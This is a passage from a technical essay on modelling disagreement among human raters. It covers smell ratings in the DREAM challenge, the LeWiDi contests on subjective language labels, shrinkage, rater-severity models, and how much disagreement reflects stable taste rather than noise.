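That success is probably misleading. A rating $y$ between 0 and 100 can't have a square larger than $100y$, so if the ratings have mean $m$, their squares average at most $100m$. The variance is the average square minus $m^2$, which gives

$$\text{variance}\le 100m-m^2=m(100-m)$$

The variance reaches this limit when every rating is either 0 or 100. With a mean of 50, the standard deviation can reach 50. With a mean of 5 it can't exceed 22, and with a mean of 1 it can't exceed 10.

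Most descriptors don't fit most molecules, so their mean ratings are usually low. When the mean is tiny, the standard deviation has to be small, and within this low range it usually grows as more people apply the word. A model that has learned only how garlicky each molecule is on average can therefore predict fairly well which molecules will have a large standard deviation for "garlic", even if it has learned nothing about why people disagree.

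Pleasantness is a better test because its means tend to be near the middle of the scale. For means between 30 and 70, the largest possible standard deviation only varies between 46 and 50, so knowing the mean helps much less in predicting the spread. The winning team's predictions of spread were also worst for pleasantness.

The team knew about the relationship and used it. In another notebook on notebook.community, it plots the standard deviation against the mean for each of the 21 attributes and fits a curve of the form

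$$100\,k_0\left(u^{k_1/2}-u^{2k_1}\right),\qquad u=\frac{m}{100}$$

which is zero when the mean is 0 or 100. With both constants set to 1, it peaks at a mean of about 40. The team then passed the fitted curves to the code for its final model. This was a sensible way to win the contest. The scoring probably encouraged it, too. The organizers compared each correlation with what shuffled data would give, and an average over 19 descriptors varies much less under shuffling than a correlation for one attribute. The same correlation therefore earned far more points for descriptors than for pleasantness.

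The limit also affects some descriptions of the data. Li and colleagues report that the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is much larger for the descriptors than for intensity and pleasantness. It can reach 4.4 when the mean is 5 but only 1 when the mean is 50. People may well disagree more about "musky" than about pleasantness, but this measure would make it look that way even if they didn't.

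One remedy is to divide the variance by $m(100-m)$, which gives a number between 0 and 1. For cyclopentanethiol and "garlic" it is about 0.67, and for the invented molecule on which everyone agrees it is about 0.01. The ratio is unreliable when the mean is close to 0 or 100, because a few ratings can change it a lot. A more robust test compares the model with a baseline that predicts the mean from the molecule's structure and the spread from the mean alone. If the two predict the mean equally well but the model does better on a proper scoring rule, it has learned something about disagreement. The DREAM correlations don't show whether any team's model did.

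### Disagreement as information

Language researchers have a broader argument for predicting distributions. The traditional approach was to reconcile raters who disagreed and keep one label per text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) lists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) and a 2022 overview by Barbara Plank among many works that favor keeping the disagreement in the data. If two of five people find a post offensive, a majority vote records it as inoffensive, and a moderator who sees only that label can't know that the post would upset many readers. The vote discards this information whether the raters disagreed because the post is ambiguous or because they have different standards.

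But some variation is just error, as when a rater misreads a sentence or presses the wrong key. Without a check, a soft label includes these errors as if they were opinions. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) calls for distributional measures only where the variation has plausible causes other than error. Finding those cases takes extra work. For the VariErr NLI dataset, four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then judged in a second round whether each label and explanation made sense.

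The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared tasks are open contests built on this argument. The first, in 2021, combined six datasets of text and images. More than 100 teams downloaded them, but few submitted predictions, perhaps because the organizers' baselines were hard to beat. The 2023 edition covered only subjective judgments of text, such as whether a post is misogynistic or hateful, and 30 teams took part. Fifteen teams entered the third edition in 2025. Its Task A was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and its Task B was to predict each rater's own label.

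Leonardelli and colleagues used four datasets:

- **Sarcasm:** about 7,000 English replies to imagined situations, which four to six people each rated from 1 to 6.
- **Irony:** about 19,000 replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, with yes-or-no labels from an average of five people.
- **Paraphrase:** 500 pairs of questions, which the same four people rated from −5 to 5 for whether they mean the same.
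- **Inference:** the 500 sentence pairs from VariErr, for which raters decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The contest used only the first round of labels, so errors that the second round caught still counted.

An average rating can correspond to an opinion that no rater holds. In the paraphrase data, for example, four people rated the similarity of "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" as −3, −1, 4 and 5. The mean is 1.25, which suggests that the questions are slightly similar.

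**How the 2025 contest scored distributions.** Earlier editions used cross-entropy, which has drawbacks as a score, such as a best possible value that depends on how much the raters disagree. The 2025 organizers replaced it with two distances that are zero for a perfect match. For irony and inference they used the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute gaps between predicted and observed shares. For the two numerical scales they used the Wasserstein distance, which *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a tenth of the raters by three points counts three times as much as moving them by one. *AcuityBench* (2026) uses the same distance to compare language models with human raters on four levels of medical urgency, since missing by three levels is much worse than missing by one.

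These distances are easy to interpret, but they aren't proper when only a few people rate each item. Suppose 10% of all readers would call a reply ironic and five of them label it. The chance that none of the five says yes is 59%. A model that predicts the true 10% then has an expected Manhattan distance of 0.24, while one that predicts 0% has 0.20. The contest therefore gave better scores to models that ignored small minorities. Squared error doesn't have this problem, even with five raters. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports a Brier score for soft labels alongside the Manhattan distance and cross-entropy, which seems better than relying on the distances alone.

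**Who won.** The table gives the Task A results for the three best systems overall and two baselines. Lower is better.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| DeMeVa | 0.79 | 0.47 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| twinhter | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Most frequent distribution for every item | 1.17 | 0.52 | 3.23 | 0.60 |
| Random predictions | 1.54 | 0.69 | 3.35 | 0.68 |

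Opt-ICL, the overall winner, is a large language model that its developers trained first on more than 40 other datasets with a lot of disagreement, then on each contest dataset. To predict one person's label for a new text, they gave the model as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. They repeated this for each rater and combined the predicted labels into a distribution. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) also gave a language model ten examples of each rater's labels and combined its predictions in the same way. The twinhter team trained a smaller model on pairs of a text and a rater.

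All three leading systems predicted distributions by predicting individuals, but the contest favored this method. The same people had labeled the training and test items, and with only four or five raters per item, the distribution depends heavily on who they are. In the paraphrase and inference data, the same four people rated every item. The results could still mean that the individual is the better target even for someone who only wants the distribution, but a developer who wants to know what the public thinks of a text has no list of the people who will read it.

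Two teams did well without modeling raters. PromotionGo entered only the irony part of Task A and tied for first with Opt-ICL. It enlarged its training data by translating texts into other languages and back, averaged several models, and trained them to minimize the absolute error that the contest used as its score. Uncertain Mis(Takes) tied for first on inference. Its developers had a language model write 128 explanations for each item and grouped those that implied one another. They expected explanations for different labels to conflict when an item is ambiguous, so they used the variety of explanations to help predict the spread of labels. This method is closer than PromotionGo's to what a distribution model for smell would need to do, which is to find signs of likely disagreement in the molecule itself.

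The gains on irony were modest. Opt-ICL's predictions differed from the observed share by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for predicting the same distribution for every reply. Opt-ICL's Manhattan distance was 0.42 because that measure counts every error twice when there are only two answers.

### Noise in small panels

Much of that 21-point error may be in the labels. If a true share $q$ of the population would give an answer, the share in a random panel of $n$ people has a standard error of

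$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

If the true share is 30%, the standard error of the observed share is 12 percentage points with 15 raters and 6.5 with 49. With five raters it is 20, and even a model that correctly predicted 30% would miss the observed share by 17 points on average. Critics of the distribution target can fairly object that a panel of 15 is large enough for a fairly reliable mean but gives only a rough idea of how opinion divides. A 30% minority could easily show up as 10% or 50%.

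As with the mean, this is a much bigger problem for testing than for training, because a model trained with a strictly proper loss can pool information across similar items. A test that compares predicted and observed shares item by item works better with many raters on fewer items. Bierling and colleagues' data would suit such a test, since with roughly 120 raters per odorant, the standard error for a 30% share is about four percentage points.

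Testing on new raters also helps. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* uses data with 100 raters per item. Its models learned from the answers of 80 raters and predicted the distribution among the other 20. All its conclusions held, so the models had not merely learned the quirks of one group of raters. Shares estimated from 20 raters are still noisy, but that noise is independent of the noise in the training labels.

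Sampling the model's answers can introduce a similar error. AcuityBench asks a language model about each case five times and treats the shares of its answers as its predicted distribution. If the model would give an answer 30% of the time, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 20 percentage points too. More samples would reduce this error and cost far less than more raters.

### People who differ and people who waver

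Suppose 30% of a panel applies "garlic" to a molecule. The same 30% might do so every time and the rest never, or everyone might be unsure and apply the word three times in ten. The soft label is 0.3 in both cases, and if each person rated the molecule only once, no choice of scoring rule will let a model distinguish them.

The standard error also depends on whether individual raters waver or differ from each other in a stable way. In a 2025 DREAM Challenges contest on predicting the smell of mixtures, at least 15 trained panelists each gave two ratings. If each panelist wavers independently between ratings, 30 ratings from 15 people are as informative as ratings from 30 people, and the standard error for a 30% share falls from 12 percentage points to 8. If panelists differ in a stable way, the second round only repeats the first, and the standard error stays at 12 points.

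A predicted distribution of ratings doesn't show whether the same people always dislike a scent or whether each person's opinion varies from day to day. A hotel choosing a scent for its lobby doesn't need to know this. It needs to know how many of tomorrow's guests will dislike the scent, and a good distribution model can predict that. The difference does matter to a company considering selling two versions of a perfume. If the buyers who disliked the first version were a stable group, a second version could win them over. If their opinions varied from day to day, the company would pay to develop another perfume for people who might have liked the first one on a different day. Reward models that output a distribution of scores have the same limitation.

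## The case for predicting each person's rating

If a model could predict each buyer's rating, the perfume company could work out whether the people who disliked its first version would like the second. Each person who wears a perfume or reads a chatbot's answer has their own reaction to it, and the panel mean is useful to them only as a guess at that reaction.

Predicting each person's rating also lets a developer decide later how to combine the ratings, which is often the contested part. From the individual targets for Ines, Karl and Mei, the developer can compute the mean, the median or the share of people above any cutoff, and can give Mei extra weight if Mei has to live with the smell. A developer with only the mean can't work out the median or the share, or change how much each person counts.

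All this assumes that the individual predictions are good.

### Individual predictions in DREAM

Eighteen teams entered the DREAM task of predicting each person's ratings. The best correlations that Keller and colleagues report (0.56 for intensity, 0.41 for pleasantness and 0.21 for the descriptors) are averages, and the correlations varied widely between people. For 16 of the 21 attributes, the correlation for the best-predicted person was above 0.5. Some of this variation is luck. With only 69 molecules, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.12, so the luckiest of 49 equally predictable people would score about 0.26 above the average.

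Predictability also depended on how people used the scale. One group of raters spread their ratings widely on all 21 attributes, while others did so only for intensity, pleasantness, "chemical" and "sweet". People who used a narrow range were generally harder to predict, but not for intensity or pleasantness, perhaps because of where the sliders started. Everyone had to move the intensity and pleasantness sliders for every smell they detected, but a rater who rarely moves the "fish" slider from zero gives a model almost nothing to learn from.

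These correlations don't show that the models learned anything about individuals. A model that gave all 49 people the same prediction would still correlate with each person's ratings, because people partly agree. The best models of the panel mean reached a correlation of 0.55 on the descriptors. If two raters correlate at 0.1 to 0.2, those same predictions would correlate with one person's ratings at 0.19 to 0.26, which is about what the individual models achieved. A fair test compares individual predictions with the predicted average, and the winning team made that comparison while tuning its method.

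### The winning method

Li and colleagues won the individual task and came second in the task on means and standard deviations. They trained a separate random forest for each person and attribute, 1,029 in all, as follows:

1. They pooled the training and leaderboard molecules, and removed the blank ratings that occurred when a person smelled nothing.
2. For pleasantness and the descriptors, they entered each molecule twice, once with its rating at the higher concentration and once with the average over both concentrations. They describe this doubling of the data as crucial.
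3. They replaced each person's rating with a blend of that rating and the panel mean.
4. They trained forests of 100 decision trees on the blended ratings. Each tree learned from a random sample of the examples and considered a random set of features at each split.
5. They added 11,786 features taken from the molecules' names. A four-letter window sliding along "acetic acid", for example, gives "ACET", "CETI" and so on. Chemical names describe structure, so molecules that share such fragments are often similar. Names alone predicted poorly, but combining them with the chemical features gave the best results.

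The blend in step 3 is

$$y=\alpha\,y_{\text{own}}+(1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{panel}}$$

A forest learns only from the person's own ratings when $\alpha=1$, and only from the average when $\alpha=0$. In cross-validation, which tests a model on molecules left out of its training, $\alpha=0.2$ worked best and $\alpha=1$ gave the worst results on the descriptors. The panel's mean "garlic" rating for cyclopentanethiol was about 43, so with $\alpha=0.2$ the blended target is 54 for someone who rated it 100 and 34 for someone who rated it zero.

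The winning model of individuals was therefore mostly a model of the average. If two raters correlate at 0.2, departures from the item effects make up 80% of the variance in one person's ratings, but only about 14% of the variance in the blended target. Still, giving the personal ratings a weight of 0.2 worked better than giving them no weight, so they contained some useful information that the average lacked.

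The blend cuts a person's scale habit to a fifth, turning Ines's +10 into +2. This suited DREAM's scoring particularly well, because the cut doesn't lower a correlation within one person's ratings. A developer who wanted to predict the actual numbers should keep nearly all of the habit, because hundreds of ratings are enough to estimate it well.

### How much weight one person's ratings deserve

Blending an individual's data with the average is an example of *shrinkage*, which means pulling a noisy estimate toward a more stable one. The best amount follows from the five-part sum. Suppose a person rates the same item $n$ times, and the panel mean and the person's scale habit are already known. After subtracting both, the person's average departure is $x=d+\bar e$, where $d$ is the stable personal difference and $\bar e$ is the average noise. Let $S$ be the variance of the stable differences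 and $N$ the variance of the noise in one rating. If a model predicts $d$ by $wx$, its expected squared error is

$$E[(d-wx)^2]=(1-w)^2S+w^2\frac{N}{n}$$

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences and the second is the cost of believing noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w=\frac{S}{S+N/n}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for stable differences and 20 points for occasion noise, so that $S=100$ and $N=400$. The table gives the best weight and the expected squared error for three ways to predict the person's stable rating, all of which account for the scale habit.

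| Ratings of the item | Best weight $w$ | Error using the panel mean | Error using the person's own average | Error using the best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 100 | 80 | 44 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 100 | 20 | 17 |

With one rating, the panel mean predicts a person's taste much better than the person's own answer does. The two are equally good after four ratings, and after 20 the panel mean adds little. The blend of the two is always at least as good as either. Personal data becomes useful sooner when ratings are less noisy. In the invented data for Ines, Karl and Mei, the stable variance is about 117 and the noise variance about 16, so even a single rating gets a weight of 0.88 in the blend.

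The 0.20 in the table matches Li and colleagues' best weight because of the variances chosen for the example. The formula applies to a person who rates the same item again, whereas Li and colleagues tuned their weight to predict ratings of other molecules. A forest can average out some noise by pooling similar molecules, which is a reason for a higher weight on personal ratings, but a person's liking for one molecule may be little help in predicting their liking for the next, which is a reason for a lower one. They also used one weight for all 21 attributes and judged it by correlation. Their result therefore doesn't show that a fifth of people's departures from the average is stable, and the stable share probably differs between kinds of judgment.

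Shrinkage also weakens the claim that developers can combine individual predictions in any way they like. The mean of the shrunken predictions is still right, but their spread is too narrow. At a weight of 0.2, the predicted personal differences have only a fifth of the variance of the real ones, and the predictions leave out occasion noise. Counting the predicted ratings below 20 will therefore usually underestimate the number of unhappy people. To avoid this, a model has to predict a range of likely ratings for each person and combine those ranges.

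### Rater-severity models

Exam boards have long had to compare students marked by different examiners, some harsher than others. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which dates from 1989, estimates the examiners' severity and the students' ability together. Applied to smell, odors take the place of students. For neighboring categories $k-1$ and $k$ on a rating scale, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\theta_j-s_r-g_i-\tau_k$$

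where $\theta_j$ is the quality of odor $j$, $s_r$ the severity of rater $r$, $g_i$ the difficulty of getting a high rating on scale $i$, and $\tau_k$ the extra difficulty of reaching category $k$. If one rater's severity is a point higher than another's, that rater's odds of choosing the higher category are about 2.7 times lower. Severity is scale habit with its sign reversed. The model predicts a probability for every category and every rater, so it avoids the problem of spreads that are too narrow.

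The basic model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and equally severe on every odor. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both assumptions and also allows for the order in which people smelled the odors. It uses ratings that 100 people, chosen at random from Bierling and colleagues' participants, gave at home. Each person rated ten odors from a set of 58. The paper treats four scales (pleasant, warm, familiar and edible) as measures of a single quality, attractiveness, and divides each scale into five categories.

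They gave each model a score estimating how well it would predict new data, with lower scores being better. A model that let raters differ in severity and consistency scored 11,159. Letting each rater be harsher on some odors than others, and each odor do better on some scales than others, lowered the score to 9,660. Allowing for order lowered it only to 9,646.

That large improvement fits the idea that people differ over particular odors as well as in their general harshness. But Mignemi and colleagues added the two kinds of term at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from differences between people. Their analysis also uses one session per person, so it can't show whether a rater who was unusually harsh on one odor across all four scales has a lasting dislike of it or was having a bad day.

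The order effects are small, but raters did distinguish more sharply between odors as they went along. A measure of sharpness rose from 0.86 at the first odor to about 1.10 by the eighth or ninth. A person's first few ratings may therefore be the least informative, which is a problem for a company that wants to learn a customer's taste from a short test. The model can't predict ratings of a new molecule, because it doesn't use chemical structure, but a developer could use it to clean up the ratings before training a model that does use structure.

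### One network with an output for each rater

Li and colleagues' forests shared information only through the panel mean, but a neural network can share more. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran gave the language model BERT a separate final layer for each rater. Each label trained the shared layers, which turn a text into numbers, and the final layer of the rater who gave it.

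Their main test used 27,665 social media posts, each labeled as hate speech or not by about three of 18 raters. The table compares this network with one trained on majority votes and with 18 separate networks, one per rater. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and flags few others.

| Model | F1 for the majority vote | Training time in minutes |
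|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| A separate network per rater | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared network, one output per rater | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The separate networks did worst, much as forests trained only on personal ratings did in DREAM. The shared network predicted the majority better than the model trained on majority votes, and took hardly any longer to train. It may have done better because each rater's labels are more consistent than the majority votes. Different people label different posts, so two posts with the same slur can get opposite majority votes even if every rater judges slurs consistently.

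The advantage depended on having many labels from each rater. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of 82 raters had given fewer than 1,000 labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that the shared network did better than the majority model on two of six emotions. After they dropped those 29 raters, it did better on four, but mostly by margins within the variation between training runs. Each emotion was rare, and some raters had never applied a given label, so their final layers had no positive examples of it to learn from.

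### Juries of predicted people

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that predicts each person's rating, so that its users can choose later how to combine the predictions. The data came from 17,280 people, most of whom had rated only about 20 online comments each for toxicity, from 0 to 4. A separate final layer for each person would have been impractical, so the network learned a short list of numbers for each person and for each group, such as a gender or political affiliation, and combined these with the text. Film recommendation systems do something similar with viewers and genres.

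A developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, say six women and six men. The system draws matching people from the dataset, predicts each one's rating of a new comment and averages the 12 predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result, along with how much the juries varied. It can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict.

On new comments, the model missed individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made the same prediction for everyone. A version given people's groups but not their identities missed by 0.81. Raters' identities therefore improved the predictions much more than their race, gender and politics did. The standard model was also less fair, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. The individual model reduced these to 0.65 and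 0.62.

Some of this success may come from learning how each person uses the rating scale. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a constant for each rater made a toxicity model far more accurate for individuals, but neither of the models they compared theirs with had such a constant. A model can lower its average error by learning that one person calls everything toxic, though this would not improve the correlations used in DREAM. Twenty ratings are probably enough to learn that, but are less likely to be enough to learn which comments offend that person more than others.

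Sixteen online moderators chose juries that were much more diverse than the dataset. Their juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments the original raters disagreed on more than usual. A developer who had trained only on averages would have needed new labels and a new model for each jury.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The three systems that did best at predicting distributions in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements contest also led Task B, which was to predict each rater's own label. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa put a rater's earlier labels in a large language model's prompt, while twinhter is a smaller trained model. The table shows each system's average error as a share of the rating scale for sarcasm and paraphrase, and its error rate for irony and inference.

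| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| DeMeVa | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| twinhter | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Most frequent label for every item | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

On irony, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than always giving the most common label. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters, 506, made the task hard. But Opt-ICL cut the error by a third on the sarcasm data, which had 872 raters and fewer labels from each. The type of answer may matter more than the number of raters. A few yes-or-no answers give much less information about a person than a few ratings on a six-point scale, which can show that someone avoids the top of the scale.

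In Opt-ICL, a rater's earlier labels produced large gains, while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. Results were more mixed for smaller models trained in the usual way, and one team got useful gains from nationality and ethnicity.

A model can also predict the ratings of groups of people who label alike. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had suggested this for datasets with too many raters to model separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that models of such clusters beat both majority-vote models and models of individual raters on subjective language tasks, and need less training than one model per rater. Clustering works like a milder form of shrinkage, since it pulls a person's predictions toward those of like-minded people instead of toward everyone's. A perfume company could cluster people the same way to decide how many versions of a perfume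 to sell.

### Data, privacy and newcomers

The obvious objection is that each person would have to supply many ratings. Keller and Vosshall's volunteers each made ten visits to a clinic, and few customers would do that to choose a perfume. Personalized reward models, which score answers for one user at a time, also have little data on each user.

Having few ratings from a person may matter less than one would expect. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual ratings on 46 English text datasets. Within a dataset, the methods were not significantly worse at predicting people who had given fewer ratings, but they were worse at predicting people who disagreed more with others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of the squared range of the scale, or 250 on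 a scale from 0 to 100.

Lowmanstone and colleagues take this as tentative good news for people who would rather not share much data. A less encouraging explanation for both findings is that the methods learn little about individuals. A method that mostly predicts the average for everyone won't improve with more ratings from one person, and it will do worst on people who are far from the average. Some of the people who disagree may also be less consistent, in which case no method could predict them well. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it compared different people and didn't test the effect of removing ratings from the same person.

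The study also advises dataset creators who want accurate models to write guidelines that increase agreement. That is reasonable when raters have misunderstood the task. But when they disagree because their tastes or values differ, such guidelines make individuals easier to predict by removing the differences the model was supposed to learn.

Privacy is a harder problem to solve, since a model that predicts someone well contains information about that person. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers could recover sensitive details, such as a rater's sexual orientation, by linking a dataset to other records. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues are particularly concerned about small groups of raters and about topics such as hate speech, where raters may not want their answers known. Researchers have used smell ratings to screen for COVID-19, so a perfume company's taste profiles could also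 reveal information about people's health. Training methods that limit any one person's influence on a model can help, but they also limit how much the model can learn about that person.

The last objection concerns people the model has never seen. With no ratings from a newcomer, $N/n$ is infinite and the best weight on personal data is zero, so a well-designed individual model predicts the average. Knowing the person's group can improve that prediction a little, as it did for Gordon and colleagues, and each new rating should improve it further. The practical difficulty is updating the model. Li and colleagues would have to train 21 new forests for each newcomer, while a language model needs only some of the person's ratings in its prompt.

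The 2025 contest didn't test how well this works for newcomers. A better test would leave some people out of training, show the model five or 20 ratings from each, and check whether it predicts their other ratings better than the panel mean does. Keller and Vosshall's data, with 1,000 stimuli per person, would suit this test well.

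## How much of the disagreement is stable

A model can learn a person's tastes only if they are stable. Suppose Mei rates a smell 7 today and would rate it 60 next week, for no identifiable reason. More data about Mei wouldn't make either number predictable, and the panel mean would be as good a prediction as any. People who favor the average as a target tend to assume that most departures from it are noise of this kind, while those who favor individual predictions assume that many are taste. Someone who wants only the distribution can leave the question open, because taste and noise both widen it.

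One round of ratings can't show how much of the disagreement is stable. Suppose a researcher subtracts each rater's tendency to rate high or low, and each odor's average, and the leftover ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. That spread could come entirely from lasting personal preferences or entirely from noise. Adding raters or odors would measure the spread more precisely but wouldn't separate preference from noise.

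A second round does. A person's leftover for one odor is $d+e_1$ in the first round and $d+e_2$ in the second, where $d$ is the stable personal difference and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise. The two leftovers have only $d$ in common. If stable differences have variance $S$ and noise has variance $N$, then

$$\text{retest correlation of the leftovers}=\frac{S}{S+N}$$

The retest correlation of the leftovers is 1 if they are all taste and 0 if they are all noise. We have to use the leftovers because raw ratings can have a high retest correlation even if $S$ is zero. A rater with no personal tastes would still rate vanilla above sweat both times.

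The time between rounds also affects how stable raters' tastes appear. Raters may remember their first answers if the gap is short, which makes their tastes look more stable than they are, but over a long gap real changes of taste count as noise. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) used four numbers to summarize how each of 1,682 people judged faces. Summaries from two separate parts of one session agreed at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while those from sessions on different days agreed at only 0.49.

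A single round of ratings can still hint that some disagreement is stable. If the people who dislike one sulfur compound more than the panel does also tend to dislike the others more, independent noise can't explain the pattern. But a preference that concerns only one molecule won't show up this way, and a blocked nose can produce a similar pattern that is gone by the next day.

### Ten odors in nine cultures

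In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, 225 people each ranked ten odors by pleasantness. The odor's identity explained 41% of the variance in the ranks. Culture explained 6%, meaning that some groups ranked particular odors higher than other groups did. Differences between people within a culture explained the remaining 54% (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). Everyone used each rank once, so none of the disagreement came from differences in how people use a rating scale.

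Even the 6% may overstate the effect of culture. When the researchers shuffled people among the cultures at random, "culture" still explained 2%. Two people from the same culture agreed on the order of about 66% of odor pairs, compared with about 64% for two people from different cultures.

The 41% is a poor guide to how much people agree about smells in general, because it depends heavily on which odors the researchers used. They chose ten that ranged from very unpleasant to very pleasant, and the average ratings of these ten varied more than those of 99.8% of random sets from the same collection. Ten odors of middling pleasantness would have produced much less agreement.

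The 54% that the paper's abstract attributes to "individual variability or personal taste" includes noise as well as preference, as the main text explains. Each person ranked the odors only once, so the rankings alone can't separate the two. Some of the noise may not have come from the raters. The Maniq, hunter-gatherers in the rainforest of southern Thailand, agreed with one another less than any other group did, and the researchers suspected that humidity had affected some of the odor samples there.

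### Repeated ratings in New York

Keller and Vosshall's study can separate taste from noise, because its raters smelled 20 of the molecules twice. Higashi analyzed the pleasantness ratings of 55 people. Rater means and molecule means accounted for 32% of the variance, which left 68%. The leftovers had a retest correlation of 0.31. The stable share of all the variance is therefore

$$0.68\times 0.31\approx 0.21$$

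and the noise is the other 0.47. So about a fifth of the variance in pleasantness ratings is stable personal difference and nearly half is noise. By the shrinkage rule, a model that has seen one rating of a molecule should expect about 31% of the person's departure from the average to recur.

This estimate is rough, and it assumes that the 20 repeated molecules are typical of the others. It probably understates the noise in an ordinary group of people, because Keller and Vosshall dropped the six worst performers, partly for inconsistency. Some of the 21% may reflect how much people stretch the scale, which also tends to be similar when they rate again. If the amount of stretching had a standard deviation of 40% across people, it would account for about four of the 21 percentage points.

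If the ranking study had the same retest correlation, its 54% would split into 17% taste and 37% noise. The share of taste was probably larger, because people who ranked the odors could smell them again and compare them side by side, which should reduce noise.

A stable fifth would be well worth predicting. The panel mean correlated with one person's pleasantness ratings at 0.51 on average, and if the figures above are right, a perfect model of each person would reach about 0.70.

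### Higashi's four models

Higashi tried to capture this stable part with a nearly ideal test for a model of individuals. The model was trained on some people's ratings, then given a limited number of ratings from a new person, and had to predict that person's other ratings. Higashi ran the test on odors and on ten public datasets of other judgments, with about 20,000 raters in all.

The model describes every item by eight coordinates. For artworks, for example, some combination of them might express how abstract a picture is. One network reads a person's ratings and condenses them into four numbers. Another turns these numbers into weights that express how much the person likes or dislikes each coordinate. The predicted rating of item $i$ by rater $r$ is

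$$\hat y_{ri}=b_r+\sum_{j=1}^{8}w_{rj}f_{ij}+u_{ri}$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the item's position on coordinate $j$, $w_{rj}$ is the person's weight on it, and $u_{ri}$ is a personal quirk about that one item. Higashi compared four versions, each of which allows people to differ in more ways than the one before:

- **Shared:** everyone has the same weights, and there are no quirks.
- **Reweighting:** people may care more or less about a coordinate, but everyone prefers the same end of it.
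- **Reversal:** weights can take any value, so some people may like what most people dislike.
- **Quirks:** people may also depart from the average on single items in ways that the coordinates don't explain.

The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and a new person's other ratings. The last column shows the further improvement when the model allows reversals.

| Judgment | Variance left after rater and item means | Ratings seen per person | Same prediction for everyone | Reweighted for the person | Gain from reversals |
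|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of faces | 47% | 20 | 0.590 | 0.622 | 0.001 |
| Artworks | 62% | 100 | 0.435 | 0.554 | 0.021 |
| Photographs (EVA dataset) | 49% | 100 | 0.425 | 0.443 | 0.020 |
| Photographs (AADB dataset) | 46% | 100 | 0.476 | 0.497 | 0.003 |
| Jokes | 60% | 50 | 0.341 | 0.400 | 0.004 |
| Pleasantness of odors | 68% | 100 | 0.513 | 0.512 | – |

Odors had the largest share of unexplained variance and were the only judgments in the table that did not benefit from personal predictions. Artworks had nearly as much unexplained variance but benefited the most. The amount of disagreement in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to whether modeling individuals will help.

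**Faces.** People differed in how much they cared about each coordinate, but hardly ever in which end they preferred. Allowing for reversals gave small gains in two face datasets, and Higashi can't yet explain them. Quirks never helped to predict ratings of new faces. In one dataset, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, and seven of them rated every face twice. The leftovers of those seven had a retest correlation of only 0.12. Yet when Higashi divided the faces into two halves, both halves showed almost the same pattern of which raters had similar tastes. A person's general taste can be measurable even when single ratings have a low retest correlation, because noise averages out over thousands of faces. Personal predictions still gained almost nothing in this dataset, because the raters agreed so closely that the average already predicted each person's ratings very well.

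**Artworks.** The main difference between people was how much they preferred figurative to abstract art. When Higashi split the artworks into halves, people's preferences in the two halves correlated at 0.96. 28% of people had the opposite preference to the majority. They were part of a single-peaked distribution that extended past zero, not a separate group. For them, a model of the average gets the direction of this preference wrong.

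That 28% comes from one group of raters, mostly Europeans who had answered an open call. When 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks, personal weights improved the correlation by 0.028, compared with 0.123 for the European group. Reducing the European data to a similar size left most of this gap, so the groups did differ. Two groups are too few to tell whether the cause was culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale. The second group also rated fashion and landscapes. People whose taste was far from the average in one domain had a weak tendency to be far from it in the others, but people who held the opposite of a common preference in one domain were no more likely to do so in another.

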